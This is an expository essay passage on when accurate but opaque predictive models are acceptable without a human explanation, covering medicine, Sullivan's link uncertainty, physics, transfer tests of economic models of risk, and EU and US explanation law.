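If a model predicts well, a hospital or a lender could use it without naming what it has learned. People in medicine, philosophy, physics and economics disagree about when this is good enough.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The case for doing without an explanation is strongest in medicine, because doctors have often had to. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Knowledge of disease is much less complete than engineers' knowledge of materials and forces, so a trial showing that a treatment works is often more reliable than the theory behind it.

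Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They had higher rates of lung cancer and death than those who did not take the supplements.

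On this view, a hospital that rejects an accurate opaque model for a less accurate readable one will miss more diagnoses, and has to show some benefit that makes up for this. Doctors' judgment isn't very transparent either. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient with several other diseases may be unable to say exactly why, and an equally qualified colleague might choose differently.

This argument works well for a model that detects a disease in a scan, where the disease is either there or not, but it is weaker for a model that guides treatment. Drug trials compare people who take the drug with people who don't, so they test what happens when doctors act, which held-out data don't, as the asthma pattern showed.

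To have the same kind of evidence for such a model as for aspirin, a hospital would have to run a trial in which doctors follow the model's advice for some patients and not for others. A large enough trial would expose the asthma problem even if nobody understood it. But patients would have to die for the trial to reveal it, whereas the Pittsburgh physicians found it by reading a rule.

### Evidence that links a model to the world

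Opacity may not be the main obstacle to understanding. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that what usually stands in the way is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain. Sullivan calls this link uncertainty, and illustrates it with a model of segregated neighborhoods by the economist Thomas Schelling:

1. Put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and leave some squares empty.
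2. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbors are of the other kind, move it to the nearest empty square.
3. Repeat until no coin needs to move.

The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where it is when outnumbered two to one. Anyone can follow the procedure, whether it is run with coins or on a computer. But when Schelling introduced the model, nobody had evidence that people move house to avoid being heavily outnumbered, so it showed only how segregation could arise. Many years later, researchers found limited evidence that such preferences are one of the actual causes. If all segregation had turned out to come from institutional racism, the model would have been just as easy to follow but would have explained none of it.

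The asthma rule supports Sullivan's argument. Everyone could read it, and what the physicians lacked was data on how hospitals had treated asthmatics.

The comparison with Schelling's model is limited because a neural network's mechanism is itself hidden. The details that Schelling's model can do without, such as the programming language, lie below the mechanism, and everyone knows that the coins move because of their neighbors. It is hard to collect evidence for a mechanism that nobody can describe. The researchers who studied sudden cardiac death could still compare heart scans of high-risk and low-risk patients using only the model's score, but they needed an idea of what to look for, which they got from the slurred heartbeat. So opacity matters in Sullivan's account too, because it makes the missing evidence harder to find.

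### What physics is for

A doctor may be content with a drug that works, but some physicists also want to know why something works. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI in physics, expects that computers will probably soon find solutions that physicists can't understand. According to Newsroom America, Krenn considers this unacceptable, because physicists aim to understand everything from first principles, and calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science". At least one such solution already exists. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands anymore") describes an AI-generated design for a better detector of gravitational waves (ripples in space), and nobody knows why the design works.

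The fusion physicist Hong Qin takes the opposite view. SciTechDaily quotes Qin as saying that "the ultimate goal of any scientist is prediction", and that someone who could predict a planet's orbit perfectly wouldn't need Newton's law of gravity.

Qin is right about the orbit. The transformer trained on simulated solar systems predicted new orbits almost perfectly, although the forces researchers extracted from it were wrong. But Newton's law also applies to a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway to the moon, and a network trained only on planets orbiting suns has no basis for predicting that spacecraft's path. Someone could train another network on spacecraft flights, but no flight data existed before the first launch.

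The rest of the disagreement is about what people want from science, which experiments can't settle. In the Nautilus essay *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer side with Krenn. They argue that technology is largely about doing a task as well as possible, while science often pursues understanding. They point out that more people play chess now than ever, although programs have long outclassed them, and that marathons still have a point, although a sports car could cover the distance in about 12 minutes.

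These examples are good reasons to expect that people will keep doing physics. They are less convincing as reasons to wait for an explanation before using a result, because detectors and defibrillators, unlike marathons, have a purpose beyond the satisfaction of the people who work on them.

Krenn's position also allows machines to do the explaining. Krenn suggests that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break incomprehensible solutions into manageable pieces. The physicists would have to understand the result without having to work out the explanation themselves.

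### Carrying a finding to a new setting

Ludwig and Mullainathan, who had people name what a network had found in mug shots, have a more practical reason for wanting findings that people can understand. They argue that it is people who apply findings from one setting to another, and that they can do this only with findings they understand. For example, someone who knows that judges respond to grooming can ask whether employers do too, while the network can only score more mug shots.

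If this is right, theories that people understand should hold up better in new settings than opaque models do. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested this on choices about risk. They gathered data from 14 papers in which people considered lotteries that pay $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise, and stated the sure payment they thought was as good as each lottery. The data covered 44 groups of participants, with 72 to 8,906 answers per group.

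One of the theories was cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat gains and losses differently. For gains, it gives a lottery the value

$$w(p)\,z_1^{\alpha} + (1-w(p))\,z_2^{\alpha}, \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

and predicts the sure payment that has the same value. Losses have their own exponent, so the theory has four numbers to fit. The other theory, expected utility, has one. The opaque methods were a random forest and kernel regression, which bases its predictions on similar lotteries in the data.

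In 38 of the 44 groups, each opaque method predicted held-out answers within the group better than both theories did. The margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the forest's.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error any of the methods could reach when fitted to the second group directly, so a ratio of 1 means the transfer added no error. With the best and worst 5% of cases left out, the ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest. The forest often did fine, but when it failed, it did much worse than prospect theory.

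The reason was the lotteries rather than the people. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had considered the same lotteries, the ranges were nearly identical for all the methods. A hypothetical example shows why new lotteries cause trouble. Suppose $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.8$, and a lottery offers an even chance of \$100 or nothing. Under prospect theory, it is worth about \$41, and the same formula gives about \$406 if the prize is \$1,000. A forest trained only on prizes of up to \$100 predicts an average of answers in its training data, so it can't predict more than \$100 unless someone in that data valued a lottery above its top prize.

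Weather forecasting seems to have a similar problem. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that AI struggles to forecast events with no precedent in its training data.

The comparison may put the forest at a disadvantage, because it was trained on only one group at a time, and training on many groups would have covered a wider range of prizes. On the other hand, 30 of the 44 groups come from one study that compared countries. If that study used the same lotteries everywhere, as seems likely, almost half of the pairs of groups involved no new lotteries, and the forest's usual loss on unfamiliar lotteries is larger than the overall figures suggest. Treating each paper as a single group gave similar results.

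Liang mentions a related finding about programs that pay poor families who meet certain conditions. Models built on economic theory gave better policy advice for new places than black boxes did, but Liang writes that more research is needed to learn how widely this holds.

These results support only part of Ludwig and Mullainathan's argument. A computer fitted prospect theory to one group and applied it to the next, and neither step required anyone to understand anything. The form of the equation carried over. People chose that form because of their ideas about how others think about risk, but a machine that came up with the same equation would have done just as well in the test.

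An understandable theory isn't guaranteed to carry over to new cases, either. Liang describes a simple theory of games in which each player assumes that the opponent moves at random and picks the best reply to that. It predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. Drew Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to recognize games in which the theory would fail, generated new games of that kind and had people play them. The theory predicted their behavior poorly.

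Opaque models sometimes work well in new places. The heartbeat model from Sweden ranked patients' risk fairly accurately in the United States and Taiwan without retraining, although its cutoff selected far too many American patients. Nobody needed to understand the model to use it in those countries, because all three places record the same kind of ECG.

The best evidence for Ludwig and Mullainathan's view comes from the same research on games, in which an opaque model helped people find a pattern they could name and apply to other games. Fudenberg and Liang looked at the games in which a machine learning model was right and the simple theory was wrong, and noticed that the players seemed to be avoiding risk. They added risk aversion to the theory. The revised theory predicted as well as the machine learning model and also did well on new games, including in a later analysis by other researchers.

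An explanation is therefore most useful for transfer when the new setting has different inputs or raises a different question. Even then, a person may not have to make the transfer, since a language model given the phrase "well-groomed" can also suggest looking at job interviews.

### Three meanings of "a human must explain"

The claim that a human must explain what a model has found can mean at least three things:

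- **Ability:** only people are capable of working out the explanation.
- **Understanding:** an explanation has to end up in someone's mind, or nobody has understood anything.
- **Responsibility:** someone has to answer for decisions based on the model.

Better machines can disprove the claim about ability, and they have already weakened it. In September 2025, Liang wrote that human expertise and intuition were still essential for turning an algorithm's output into testable hypotheses, and left open whether language models could take over that step. Language models can now do much of that work for text.

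AI models have improved quickly at physics too. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) describes a test built by the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague. They collected other physicists' unpublished findings, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day to work out. In preliminary results from September 2026, the best models solved about 60% of the problems. When the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%.

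A physics problem with a definite answer is easier in one respect than a puzzling pattern in hospital records, because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. The Pittsburgh records didn't contain the reason for the asthma pattern, so neither a machine nor a person who knew nothing about hospitals could have found it from the records alone. A machine that could also read the treatment guidelines and question the staff might well have found it.

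However good machines become, they can't understand something on a physicist's behalf, just as a teacher can't teach a class a proof merely by understanding it. The physicist has to understand the explanation, but it could come from a machine, as it did when grandmasters learned from studying AlphaZero's moves. Kempes and Krakauer compare a superintelligent AI to an alien that arrives already knowing the answers, and expect that learning from it could take generations.

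People also disagree about whether a machine could understand something. If it could, it might understand a finding that no human does. That probably wouldn't satisfy Krenn, who objects that physicists would be left out, but it might satisfy someone who only wants a reliable explanation to exist.

Responsibility for a decision doesn't depend on who can explain it best. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan remains responsible for the refusal, however capable its model is, unless lawmakers assign that responsibility to someone else.

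### What the law requires

Laws already require some organizations to give reasons. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract following an automated credit assessment.

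The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from the personal data to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result, which a company can find out by changing an input and running the model again. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

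Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision that relied on one of the high-risk systems the act lists. These include many systems used for credit scoring, hiring and school admissions. The organization using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, so the original date may not apply.

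American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't specific enough. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision.

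The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways of finding the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as these invented scores show:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
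|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 12 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 30 | 32 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's main problem is debt, with a gap of 10 points against 2 for time in the job. Compared with all applicants, the main problem is time in the job, with a gap of 15 points against 12 for debt. Here a lender can list both factors and avoid choosing between them, but according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, so a lender with many factors will leave some out. An applicant who wants to know what to fix would usually be better off with the comparison to people who just passed.

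All these rules are about explaining the decision, and none requires anyone to explain why the pattern behind it exists. The commentary even allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore comply without knowing why people who have moved recently are less likely to repay, or whether moving itself affects repayment.

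The rules also make the organization responsible for the explanation, but don't require a person to write it. A bank could have a language model draft its letters, and would still be responsible for any false reasons in them. European data protection law comes closest to requiring a human. When a company makes certain important decisions entirely by computer, the people affected generally have the right to give their side, contest the result and have a person step in. That person needs the authority to overrule the model and a good sense of when it is wrong. In the apartment experiments, even people who could see all of a model's weights often failed to notice its mistakes.
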